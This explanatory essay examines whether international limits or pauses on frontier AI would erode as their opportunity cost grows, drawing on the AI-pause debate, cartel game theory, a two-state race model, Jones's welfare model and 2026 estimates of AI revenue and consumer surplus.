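# The rising opportunity cost of limits on frontier AI

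## The claim that a limit on AI grows costlier every year

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up. When governments or companies restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI), they give up what the forbidden systems would have produced, such as earlier medicines, cheaper software, profits and perhaps military strength. Campaigners and many researchers have asked for such restrictions since 2023 because they believe the most capable systems may become dangerous. Whether a restriction could last depends partly on how its opportunity cost changes. If AI grows more useful every year, keeping the restriction means giving up more every year, and the people who enforce it may become less willing to do so, although they may also see more reason to continue if AI grows more dangerous.

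A limit is any binding or promised restriction on developing, training or selling a technology. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so one year's frontier models are ordinary a year or two later. Developers train a model on large amounts of text and other data, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Many proposals define their limits by compute because a large training run needs many specialised chips, which inspectors can look for.

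A freeze bans training models more capable than today's but leaves today's in use. Pacing slows the growth of capability to give safety work more time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how a laboratory might slow down, treats a pause as extra time spent at one level of capability while the laboratory's computing power keeps growing. When the pause ends, the laboratory can use that computing power to make up some of the lost time, so development finishes late by less than the length of the pause. Part of what a freeze gives up is therefore only postponed. The spare computing power also gives laboratories a reason to break the freeze, because the first to do so can make a large jump in capability quickly.

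### The argument from growing cost

The forgone value of a limit is the yearly benefit that would have existed without it, minus the benefit that exists with it. The case for expecting limits on AI to wear out compares this quantity for AI and for oil:

1. A limit on AI forgoes benefits that people would otherwise have had.
2. An embargo on oil forgoes benefits too, but their yearly value is roughly stable.
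3. The yearly value that a limit on AI forgoes keeps growing, because the forbidden systems would have been better each year and more people would have used them.
4. Participants abandon a limit once its cost outgrows their reason for bearing it.

So if the reason for taking part stays only as strong as it was at the start, participants will drop a limit on AI sooner than an oil embargo that cost them the same in its first year.

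Few people dispute that limiting AI means giving up some benefits. *Stop the AI Pause*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, lists medical advances and cheaper energy among the things a pause might delay or lose. Oil's value is only roughly stable. Its price can double within a year or two, but its usefulness changes slowly, and a barrel will move a lorry about as far next year as it does now.

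The fourth premise matters so much because an embargo works only if many states keep enforcing it. Oil that one country refuses to buy can go by tanker to another, often at a discount. A state that leaves the embargo gains the discount and makes the others' sacrifice less useful, which gives them a reason to leave too. Defection means breaking or abandoning an agreed limit while others still keep it. Enforcement fatigue, which often comes first, is a gradual decline in the participants' willingness to bear the costs. A freeze on AI has the same weakness, since a country outside it could attract the chips, researchers and customers.

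### Its proponents

In March 2023 about 30,000 people signed a letter that called on laboratories to pause the training of AI systems. That September the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement concerned with doing the most good, opened a *Debate series* on whether to push for a pause. In the series, Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, argued against an indefinite pause. He expected the benefits, chiefly more time for safety research, to diminish as a pause lengthened, and thought the drawbacks might grow until they outweighed the benefits. He compared countries that would defect from a pause to tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would gain from a common minimum tax on capital, yet havens persist because each one profits from staying out. Barnett thought the gain from defecting on AI would be far larger, because a country that did so might become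 richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

He also said that enforcing a limit becomes more expensive over time. He estimated that human-level AI might eventually need only about 10^24 FLOP of training compute, which cost around a million dollars in 2023. The price of computation had halved every two or three years since 1945. At that rate, an international ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive would lose its effect in about a decade, and better algorithms would shorten the time further. Oil embargoes don't have this problem, because producing oil in secret doesn't get cheaper each year.

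Barnett did not conclude from this that a pause must collapse. He expected frontier development to continue somewhere unless there was something like a world government. But he put the chance at 10% to 50% that society would impose legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date, and he gave examples of temporary moratoria that led to lasting restrictions. The 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium, meant to last three months, became part of a phase-out. He feared that states would build a worldwide police apparatus to enforce the limit as much as he feared that they would abandon it. A growing opportunity cost therefore does not by itself imply that participants will defect, because much depends on how hard somebody is willing to enforce the limit.

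Barnett sharpened the point about cost in a later post, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, which was online by March 2026. Supporters of a pause often say they favour technology and growth, with AI as the one exception. *We're not ready*, for example, describes "a strong default" to thinking scientific progress good but calls AI "a big exception", and puts the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if development continues on roughly its present course. Barnett replied that the exception will lose credibility as AI accounts for more of economic growth. Simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise growth rates tenfold or more. Stopping it would then mean stopping nearly all growth, much as a pause on electricity in 1880 would have held back most other technologies.

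This establishes that the opportunity cost of the exception rises. Whether the exception becomes less reasonable also depends on the danger, and Barnett's view of the danger rests on a moral position that many readers will not share. He counts future digital minds among those whose lives matter, so he sees human extinction as a terrible loss but not the loss of everything. Someone who gives human extinction more weight can accept the whole argument about growth and still want the pause.

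Michael Dickens, who supports a pause, uses the same economic premise to argue for pausing soon. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) responds to people who would wait until AI can do most jobs as well as skilled humans. By then, he writes, there will be immense amounts of money to make by going further, and industry lobbyists will fight hard against a pause. He adds that AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, perhaps until one person in a garage can do what used to take a team of specialists, and inspectors would struggle to catch that.

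His argument is about how hard it is to start a pause late, which differs somewhat from how hard it is to keep one that began early. Under an early freeze, nobody has used the forbidden systems, so no customer has lost a service and no firm has lost a product line. An oil embargo, by contrast, takes away something buyers had the year before. People may therefore object less to forgoing a large benefit than to losing a smaller one they already have.

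### The reply from growing danger

Those who expect limits to last can accept that the cost grows. They add:

1. The danger from AI grows with its capability.
2. The growing danger becomes visible, through accidents, misuse and test results.
3. Visible danger renews the participants' reason for bearing the cost of the limit.

So long as the reason grows at least as fast as the cost, support holds.

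Another contribution to the 2023 debate made this case for a conditional pause, which would begin only when tests find dangerous abilities in a model. It argued that the will to pause should rise as evidence of risk becomes easier to interpret, and that a pause that starts later should last longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to halt development, relies on a similar trend. It would take effect in stages, with cheaper measures first and more substantial ones as political will increases. (Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field.) But the draft rejects waiting until danger is evident, because nobody can yet reliably predict when a system will acquire a dangerous ability. Even Barnett wrote in 2023 that public attention to AI risks would grow roughly in proportion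 to how impressive the systems became. He has since described his support for leaving AI unregulated as temporary. He thinks existing systems are no riskier than smartphones but expects future ones to be more capable, and for that stage he proposes liability rules and economic rights for AIs rather than a pause.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a game theory preprint, offers the most systematic evidence for rising concern. It models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Pausing is in each state's own interest once that state assigns a high enough cost to loss of control, relative to the other quantities in the model. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. As evidence that this perceived cost is rising, the paper cites a 2023 YouGov poll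 in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and a 2025 finding that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It also cites an American executive order of October 2023 that required developers to share safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park the next month, and the later creation of a network of national safety institutes.

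This support is weaker than it looks. The polls used different questions, so the rise from 43% to 64% does not show a trend. The second figure also comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and with which two of the preprint's authors are affiliated. None of the government measures forbade anyone to train a model, so they show only that governments would act on their concerns when they had little to lose. Roussel and colleagues also measure the harm from loss of control relative to the benefit of winning safely, which they fix at 1. If the benefit grows as fast as the fear, this ratio stays the same, so polls about fear alone cannot show whether it has changed.

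In 2023, a commenter under the post on conditional pauses argued that the length of a pause should depend on the ratio of its opportunity cost to the risk of catastrophe from ending it. The commenter expected both to rise and did not claim to know which would rise faster, but would not have been surprised to see the cost "shoot up". A fivefold increase in scale might one day automate a further 1% to 7% of a nation's economy, and a month's delay would then be a huge loss. The post's author guessed that clearer risks would outweigh the rising cost, since governments seem to fear danger more than they regret lost output, and gave the COVID lockdowns as an example. Governments did accept an enormous loss of output at short notice, but commenters in a later discussion of AI pauses recalled that lockdowns became broadly unpopular after the first round.

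That later discussion followed Katja Grace's *AI pause* (2026). Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, rejects the idea that society has a fixed stock of "pausing credit" which an early pause would waste. She argues that a first pause builds the machinery for a second and shows the public, which dislikes AI but feels powerless, that institutions can steer it. She also notes the opposite worry, that the public may turn against a pause if no disaster appears imminent. This worry is a serious problem for the reply, because a freeze that works keeps more capable models from appearing and so prevents much of the fresh evidence of danger that was supposed to renew support. Pacing has less of this problem, because new models still appear and can still alarm people.

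### Which cost, and whose

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "cost". The cost of a limit is the value it removes, which is less than the total value of AI. In an invented example, AI yields benefits worth 100 this year and, without a freeze, would yield 150 next year and 225 the year after. Under a freeze, the benefits would still rise to 120 and then 140, because firms would keep finding uses for existing models. The forgone value would be 30 in the first year and 85 in the second. That is fast growth, but 85 is far below the 225 that an opponent of the freeze might quote.

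How far below depends on what can still improve under the limit. One commenter on Barnett's later post expected growth above 5% a year even if AI's basic intelligence stopped at 2027 levels, because engineers would keep adapting the models to robots. A reply pointed out that most pause proposals would restrict the supply of chips, which robotics also needs, especially to generate training data in simulation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes AI methods, applications and adoption, which advance at different speeds, and expects the large economic effects to take decades. If that is right, a freeze on new methods would have little economic effect at first, while businesses are still adopting the old ones. The larger loss would come later, when the models that the freeze prevented would have reached ordinary workplaces.

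The private cost of a limit falls on particular people, and the social cost is what society as a whole gives up. A limit deprives an AI company of profits it can estimate and patients of treatments nobody has discovered yet, while a worker whom the next model would have replaced may gain. A loss of control over AI would harm everyone, not only the developer, so developers have a strong and immediate reason to oppose a limit even where society would gain from it. Dickens allows that job losses could create enough public anger to outweigh this economic incentive, in which case AI's usefulness would strengthen support for restricting it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose group proposes a temporary American and Chinese pause, told Semafor in July 2026 that to benefit from the growth "you need to avoid the risks involved". The social cost of a limit is therefore less than the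 full value of the forgone benefits, because a catastrophe might have wiped them out.

Governments act on the cost they perceive, which may be well above or below the actual cost. The commenter who proposed the ratio noted that one person may foresee, years before decision-makers do, the growth that a pause would delay. Perceived danger can also differ from actual danger, but an accident can correct that perception in a day, whereas a cure that nobody found goes unreported. If a country broke the limit and visibly prospered, the forgone value would become just as plain.

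Finally, a state may limit its own AI development or a rival's. A state that limits its own gives up the benefits directly, whereas one that refuses to sell chips to a rival loses the sales but keeps the technology. Its reason for denying AI to the rival also grows as AI becomes more valuable. The argument from growing cost is therefore much weaker for export controls, and a long-lived export control is poor evidence that a state would hold back its own laboratories for as long. A mutual freeze limits both countries, and the leader's advantage can shrink while it lasts. In the simulations of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower that needs 12 months to catch up when a pause begins needs just under 6 after both sides have complied for 24 months.

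### What evidence would count

The value forgone under an oil embargo is fairly easy to track from prices and volumes. For AI, the closest equivalent is how much more users would pay for the next model than for the current one, and how quickly they would adopt it. Total spending on AI would overstate the forgone value. Measures of visible danger include the number and severity of reported incidents, published safety tests, and polls that repeat the same question. Measures of enforcement include inspections, prosecutions, licences, exemptions, and whether participants withdraw.

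If enforcement weakened when forgone value rose but the danger stayed the same, that would support the argument from growing cost. A jump in the oil price during an embargo comes close to such a test, because it makes the embargo more expensive without changing the reason for it. The reply would gain support if governments tightened a limit after a frightening event even though its cost was rising, and especially if they kept it tight after the event had left the news. Years in which cost and danger rise together provide little evidence unless one rises first. Formal repeal is a poor measure here, because a government that no longer wants a limit can keep the law in place and grant exemptions until little of the limit remains.

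## When a growing prize makes an agreement harder to keep

No court can make a sovereign state keep an agreement on AI, so the agreement lasts only while each participant expects to do better inside it than outside. Firms that fix prices are in the same position, because antitrust law makes their agreements unenforceable. Economists have modeled when such firms keep to the agreed price and when they undercut it. In these models, a growing prize can break an agreement or strengthen it, depending on what else grows.

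### The gain from defecting and the loss from collapse

In a repeated game, the same parties decide every year whether to keep an agreement. A party that defects collects a one-time gain, G. The others then stop cooperating, which costs the defector an amount L in every later year. How heavily those losses weigh depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to next year's gains relative to this year's. The losses add up to δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which equals L × δ/(1 − δ). A party therefore keeps the agreement as long as

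G ≤ L × δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose a government has a discount factor of 0.8, would gain 10 by defecting, and would then lose 4 a year because the agreement collapsed. The future losses are worth 4 × 0.8/0.2 = 16, which is more than the gain, so the government is better off keeping the agreement. A less patient government, with a discount factor of 0.7, would value the same losses at 9.3 and defect at once.

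If the gain grows by 25% a year and nothing else changes, it reaches 12.5 in year 1, 15.6 in year 2 and 19.5 in year 3. The future losses are still worth 16, so the agreement fails in year 3. This example shows the effect of a rising opportunity cost when the danger stays constant.

The yearly loss may grow too. If it grows by 10% a year, a party that looks ahead multiplies each further year's loss by 0.88, which is 0.8 for discounting times 1.1 for growth. At the start the future losses are worth 4 × 0.88/0.12, or about 29, and that figure rises by 10% a year. In year 8 the gain is 59.6 and the losses are worth 62.9. In year 9 the gain is 74.5 and the losses are worth 69.2, so the party defects. The agreement lasts six years longer than it would with a constant yearly loss, even though the loss grows less than half as fast as the gain.

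When gain and loss grow at the same rate, growth makes the agreement easier to keep. If both grow at 10%, the losses stay about 2.9 times as large as the gain, compared with 1.6 times without growth. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, reaches the same result for price-fixing firms. As long as no new competitors arrive, firms in a steadily growing market behave as if they were more patient, because their current profits are small compared with future ones.

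For an agreement on AI, G would include the revenue and military lead that a defector could gain, and L would include the added risk it would face in an unrestrained race. Those who reply that the danger is growing too are in effect saying that L also grows. The example shows that the agreement can last a long time even if L grows more slowly than G, although G will eventually overtake L if it keeps growing faster forever.

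These dates assume that nobody foresees the end. If both parties know that the agreement will collapse in year 3, each has nothing further to lose by defecting in year 2, so both defect then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so an agreement with a known date of failure may never begin. Ivaldi and colleagues make a similar point about a market on the verge of collapse, where firms have almost no future profits to lose. Much of the reason to defect early is fear that the other party will defect first. A gain that grows by 25% a year and is discounted by a factor of 0.8 a year has the same present value whenever a party takes it, so a party that was sure nobody else would defect would do better to wait and enjoy the agreement in the meantime.

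In practice nobody knows the date. Suppose some outside event has a fixed chance of ending the agreement each year. A party then multiplies its discount factor by the chance that the agreement survives the year. In the example without growth, a 10% chance of collapse each year lowers the factor from 0.8 to 0.72 and the value of future losses from 16 to 10.3, just above the gain of 10. At 11%, the value falls below the gain. Uncertainty about the date can therefore sustain an agreement, but only if the parties think collapse is unlikely in any one year.

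### Temporary booms and lasting growth

A temporary boom makes a cartel harder to sustain than steady growth does. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) models price-fixing firms in a market with fluctuating demand. The firms see the level of demand before setting their prices. In a boom, a firm that undercuts the others captures an unusually large market. Its punishment, the loss of profits in later years, is no larger than usual, because a boom this year does not make one more likely next year.

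Ivaldi and colleagues calculate the size of the effect for two identical firms. In a stable market, the firms can keep their price high if their discount factor is at least 0.5. If demand varies randomly between 50% above and 50% below its average, they need at least 0.6. If demand instead grows steadily by 10% a year, about 0.45 is enough.

A boom need not destroy the cartel. In the 1984 working-paper version, Rotemberg and Saloner let the firms lower their price in a boom until undercutting is no longer profitable. The firms collude less for a while, and nobody has to carry out the punishment. But if the firms can choose only between the full monopoly price and open competition, cooperation disappears whenever demand passes a certain level. A freeze on AI is closer to the second case, since a state either trains a more capable model or does not. Pacing rules could be loosened when the temptation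 to break them was greatest.

*The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) models firms that can foresee the business cycle. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to collude in a recession, when a price war would cost them little future profit. At the same level of demand, prices are therefore lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. *Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997) reaches a compatible result for markets that switch between fast and slow growth. If fast growth tends to continue, the highest price a cartel can sustain is at least as high in booms as in recessions.

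Few people on either side of the AI debate expect the technology's value to fall back after a good year, so lasting growth is the better comparison. In that case, a growing prize alone is not enough to break an agreement. The agreement would be in danger when participants expected it to protect them less in future, for example because extra years no longer helped safety research much, as Barnett expected would happen in a long pause.

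Growth can fail to help a cartel in several ways, each with a plausible counterpart in AI. One appears in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, which examines firms whose factories are too small to serve the whole market. When demand rises, these firms earn more even during a price war, so they can lose less by cheating while profits under the agreement are growing. If an AI race also made its participants richer every year, the prospect of returning to it would do less to deter them from breaking an agreement.

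New entrants also make an agreement harder to keep. In the model that Ivaldi and colleagues use, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, three need 0.67, and at 0.8 no more than five can collude, because adding firms shrinks each one's share of the joint profit but not the market it could capture by defecting. *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* (Vasconcelos, 2008) shows that the prospect of entry alone can undo a cartel in a growing market, because defecting early and starting a price war also keeps the newcomer out for longer. Two leading AI powers might likewise break a freeze partly to get further ahead before a third country could join them.

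Drastic innovation is probably the most serious of these problems for AI. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that each year face some chance that an innovation will drive one or both of them from the market. A 20% chance raises the discount factor they need to keep cooperating from 0.5 to 0.625. Once the chance reaches 50%, even very patient firms won't cooperate, because future cooperation is too unlikely to be worth protecting.

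How well the cartel models fit real cartels is disputed. Rotemberg and Saloner cite price wars among American railways in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, which broke out when demand was high, and they find that cement prices tended to fall in good times. But they acknowledge that specialists generally associated price wars with recessions. So the models are more useful for deciding which quantities to compare than for predicting when a particular agreement will break.

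### A race that only one state can win

A repeated game needs a defector whom the others can punish. A state that broke a freeze and reached superintelligence first might be beyond punishment. In the two-state game of Roussel and colleagues, each side chooses only once whether to race or pause, and the result depends on five quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the states are equal.
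- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1 and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. It is a multiple of the value of a safe win and may exceed 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far a lead in capability decides the race. When σ is small, even a slight lead nearly guarantees victory.
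- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control. A state that pauses has s = 1. A state that races has s = 0.85, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe.

Racing also speeds up a state's progress. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the states are equal. With σ = 0.1, racing while an equal rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%.

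With equal states and W = 1, each state expects a payoff of 0.5 if both pause. If one races alone, it wins 82% of the time and loses control in 15% of those wins, so it expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two payoffs are equal when C is about 1.6, so a state whose rival is pausing will also pause if it considers a loss of control at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival is racing, the state will pause only if C is at least about 8.9.

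These thresholds separate the paper's four "strategic worlds." For two equal states, a C below 1.6 leads to Preemption, in which both race even though they may expect ruin. A C between 1.6 and 8.9 leads to Trust, in which neither state has a reason to race if the other pauses, or to pause if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. A C above 8.9 leads to Safe Harmony, in which each pauses whatever the other does.

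The fourth world, Subversion, requires a gap between the leader and the laggard. If the leader's advantage is 0.2 and the other values stay the same, the leader wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice. For any C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. The laggard is more likely to defect here, whereas in the cartel models the firm with lower costs is more likely to defect because it has less to fear from a price war. If the gap narrows during a pause, as in the simulations mentioned earlier, the laggard becomes easier to keep in the agreement and the leader becomes harder to keep. Closing a gap of 0.1 lowers the laggard's threshold from 2.8 to 1.6 and raises the leader's from 0.4 to 1.6.

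The thresholds are sensitive to the other assumptions. The following values assume two equal states and come from putting different numbers into Roussel and colleagues' equations.

| Assumptions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (W = 1, s = 0.85, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser still gets 0.3 (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
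| Racing carries a 5% risk (s = 0.95) | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Racing carries a 25% risk (s = 0.75) | 0.8 | 15.8 |

Because C is a ratio, a growing prize weakens the agreement only when it grows by a larger percentage than the harm from losing control. Suppose a safe win is worth 100 and the harm from losing control is 200, so C is 2 and a mutual pause can hold. If the prize grows by a little over a quarter and the harm stays the same, C drops below 1.6 and both states race.

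Danger can also grow without changing the ratio. Evidence that a race is more likely to end in catastrophe changes s rather than C. Raising the risk from 5% to 25% lowers the threshold for a mutual pause from 2.9 to 0.8, even if the catastrophe would be no worse. But the higher risk makes pausing alone much harder, because in this model a state that takes more risk also moves faster. The kind of prize also matters. Medicines and cheap software that spread to the losing country reduce W and make a pause easier to keep, while a military lead increases W. If years of progress make the route to superintelligence clearer, σ will fall and the thresholds will rise, regardless of what happens to the prize.

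The model understates what states would give up by pausing. It assumes that when both states pause, one of them still wins safely and collects the full prize, so neither gives anything up by waiting. If a mutual pause instead delays the prize by a year and the states use a discount factor of 0.8, the threshold for equal states rises from 1.6 to 2.4. It rises to 3.6 with a three-year delay, and to 5.7 if the pause means that nobody ever gets the prize. The published thresholds omit the opportunity cost that is central to the argument from growing cost, so they fit a short pause better than an open-ended freeze.

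Roussel and colleagues argue that rising fear brings a moratorium closer, which assumes that the other variables stay stable. Their own paper gives reason to doubt this. They report that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after a public statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition. They also cite, as evidence of rising concern, a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, whose companies went on to train more capable models. Their conduct is consistent with fear and the expected prize rising together, but also with Trust, where a worried competitor keeps racing because it doubts the others would stop. The polls cited in the paper mostly record American opinion, but a mutual pause needs both states to pass the threshold.

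The 15% risk of catastrophe is also a judgement. In one survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, and median forecasts of extinction itself are often around 5%. Neither result yields 15%, and if the risk were 5%, the threshold would be almost twice as high.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Their game is played only once, so it cannot show how long a moratorium would last. In a game played over time, they expect pausing to remain rational until a state would gain less from further safety work than from getting ahead of its rival. They suspect more players would make a moratorium harder, and uncertainty about who is ahead would make it easier. A third option, in which a state continues development with more attention to safety, might be rational in a narrow range of conditions. They also treat each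 state as a single actor, although a government facing an election may prefer a short-term gain to the country's long-term interest. Such a government would have a low discount factor in the repeated game.

### When more money adds little welfare

People who argue from rising opportunity cost usually measure the prize in money. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for the growth AI might bring. His answer depends mostly on how much extra money benefits people who are already rich.

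Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, measures welfare with a utility function, which assigns a number to each level of consumption. The parameter γ determines how quickly additional consumption loses value. If average American consumption today is 1, utility is 6 + log c for γ = 1 and 7 − 1/c for γ = 2. Jones chose the constants 6 and 7 so that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, in line with American estimates of roughly $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption.

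If a limit holds consumption at today's level while AI would have doubled it, then quadrupled it, then multiplied it by eight, the consumption that people forgo grows from 1 to 3 to 7 times today's level. With γ = 2, the loss of utility grows from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and can never exceed 1. With γ = 1, it grows from 0.7 to 1.4 to 2.1 and has no upper bound. Whether the loss soon levels off or keeps rising therefore depends on γ, even though the forgone consumption is the same. Jones finds the implications of γ = 1 unappealing when growth is extreme, and much of the economic literature uses values above 1.

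In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a yearly chance of human extinction. Society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. At a yearly risk of 1%, that ratio is 10. With γ = 1, the value of life rises from 6 to 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, so society would use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it would stop after 4.5 years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the ratio is 5, below the current value of 6, so society should not use AI at all for either value of γ. Jones says he made up the two risk rates to illustrate the trade-off.

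In this model, people become less willing to take risks as AI makes them richer, because they have more to lose and less to gain. This is nearly the opposite of the argument from growing cost.

The second model treats the danger as a one-time risk when society adopts AI, and it sets growth without AI at 2% a year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
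|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, moving from very fast growth to infinite consumption justifies only about two more percentage points of risk. Health is the main exception, because additional years of life don't lose value the way additional consumption does. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If society gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk with infinite consumption and longer lives rises above 90%. The welfare lost to a limit on AI would thus rise steadily mainly if the limit kept people from living longer. An exemption for medical uses could reduce that loss, provided that the models still allowed were good enough for the research.

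The welfare lost by limiting AI also differs between countries, because poorer people gain more from additional consumption. Under Jones's formula, with γ = 2, a growth rate of 10% and a yearly risk of 2%, Americans with average consumption should refuse AI, but anyone who consumes less than about 86% of that average should use it for a while. Rich countries could therefore lose little by keeping a limit while poorer participants had good reason to leave the agreement.

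Jones calculates what would be best for humanity as a whole, assuming no one is racing. A company's shareholders care about dollars, regardless of how much those dollars would add to the average person's welfare. A lead over a military rival is no less valuable when both countries are richer, so the levelling off that Jones finds for consumption may not apply to the part of the prize that worries governments most. He also leaves out the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger. He notes that delay may be best until the risk can fall no further, and that society would then face his model's choice between using AI and giving it up.

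## What a freeze in autumn 2026 would give up

If every country with a leading AI laboratory had agreed to a freeze on 1 October 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the most capable models still allowed, users would have lost nothing on the first day. The forgone value would have accumulated after that.

A rough estimate needs only three numbers. V is the yearly value of AI when the freeze begins. That value would grow at a yearly rate g if new models kept arriving, and at a lower rate a if people only went on adopting the existing ones. The forgone value in year t is then

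V × [(1 + g)^t − (1 + a)^t].

In this example, V is $100 billion and g is 100%, so AI's value would double every year without a freeze. The table shows the loss in billions of dollars for two values of a, alongside the loss from an oil embargo that withholds 2 million barrels a day, priced at $80 a barrel.

| Year | AI's value without a freeze | Forgone if a = 50% | Forgone if a = 90% | Oil embargo |
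|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 10 | 58 |
| 2 | 400 | 175 | 39 | 58 |
| 3 | 800 | 463 | 114 | 58 |

The oil figure is the full market price of the oil. This overstates the loss, because buyers find other suppliers, but by about the same amount each year. In both cases, the freeze costs less than the embargo at first, but its cost overtakes the embargo's in the second or third year.

A small gap between the two rates delays the rise in cost but doesn't prevent it. The first year's loss is V × (g − a), so narrowing the gap from 50 points to 10 cuts that loss to a fifth. When a is close to g, the loss in a later year t is roughly V × t × (g − a) × (1 + g)^(t − 1). The formula includes t because each year adds one more missed improvement, and (1 + g)^(t − 1) because each improvement would have applied to a larger total. For a = 90%, this gives $120 billion in year 3, close to the exact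 $114 billion.

The formula treats both rates as constant, but both would change over time. Adoption slows once most of the people who want a technology have it. If a were 90% in the first year, 50% in the second and 20% in the third, the losses would be 10, 115 and 458. The loss would be small in the first year, but by the third it would be about as large as if adoption had been slow throughout. A g of 100% makes sense only for the first few years, because a technology worth $100 billion that doubled in value every year would outgrow the present American economy in its ninth year.

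### What AI is worth now

Most public estimates of AI's value start from company revenue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its booked revenue before selling shares in autumn 2026. That revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). An amended filing gave third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

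A run rate multiplies a recent month's revenue by twelve. Anthropic's was $65 billion at the end of July, much more than its revenue of about $35 billion for the year to September. The second figure is calculated from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which gives revenue of a little over $6.6 million per employee and about 5,300 employees. A run rate describes a fast-growing company's present size better than last year's revenue does, but it can overstate annual revenue if the month was unusually good.

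OpenAI's figures are less reliable because it had not yet published a prospectus. In August, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that its run rate had passed $40 billion, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. OpenAI later told investors that revenue had grown by 70%. Some of them added 70% to the $40 billion and arrived at $70 billion, but the figure for September was about $50 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) attributes the mistake to investors applying Anthropic's calculation method to OpenAI, which uses a different one.

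Growth rates depend heavily on the period measured. Anthropic's revenue multiplied by 2.4 in the second quarter and by about 1.5 in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss. At the second quarter's pace, revenue would multiply by about 36 in a year, and at the third quarter's by less than five. Both rates are far above the 100% in the example, but a young company can grow much faster than the value of the whole technology by taking customers from its rivals.

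Even accurate revenue figures would be a poor measure of what a freeze gives up. Today's models would stay on sale, so today's revenue would continue. Revenue also leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price, and it includes the cost of providing the service. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so its spending on computing, research and salaries exceeded what its customers paid. A price cut can also lower revenue while helping customers. OpenAI cut the price of its cheaper models in 2026, and a user who gets the same answers for less money is better off but adds less to revenue.

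Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, measured it by asking American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to estimate how much the average user would need to be paid. It was $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying these amounts by 12 months and by the number of adult users, which rose from 99 million to 115 million, gives a yearly surplus of $116 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page put it at $183 billion in July 2026.

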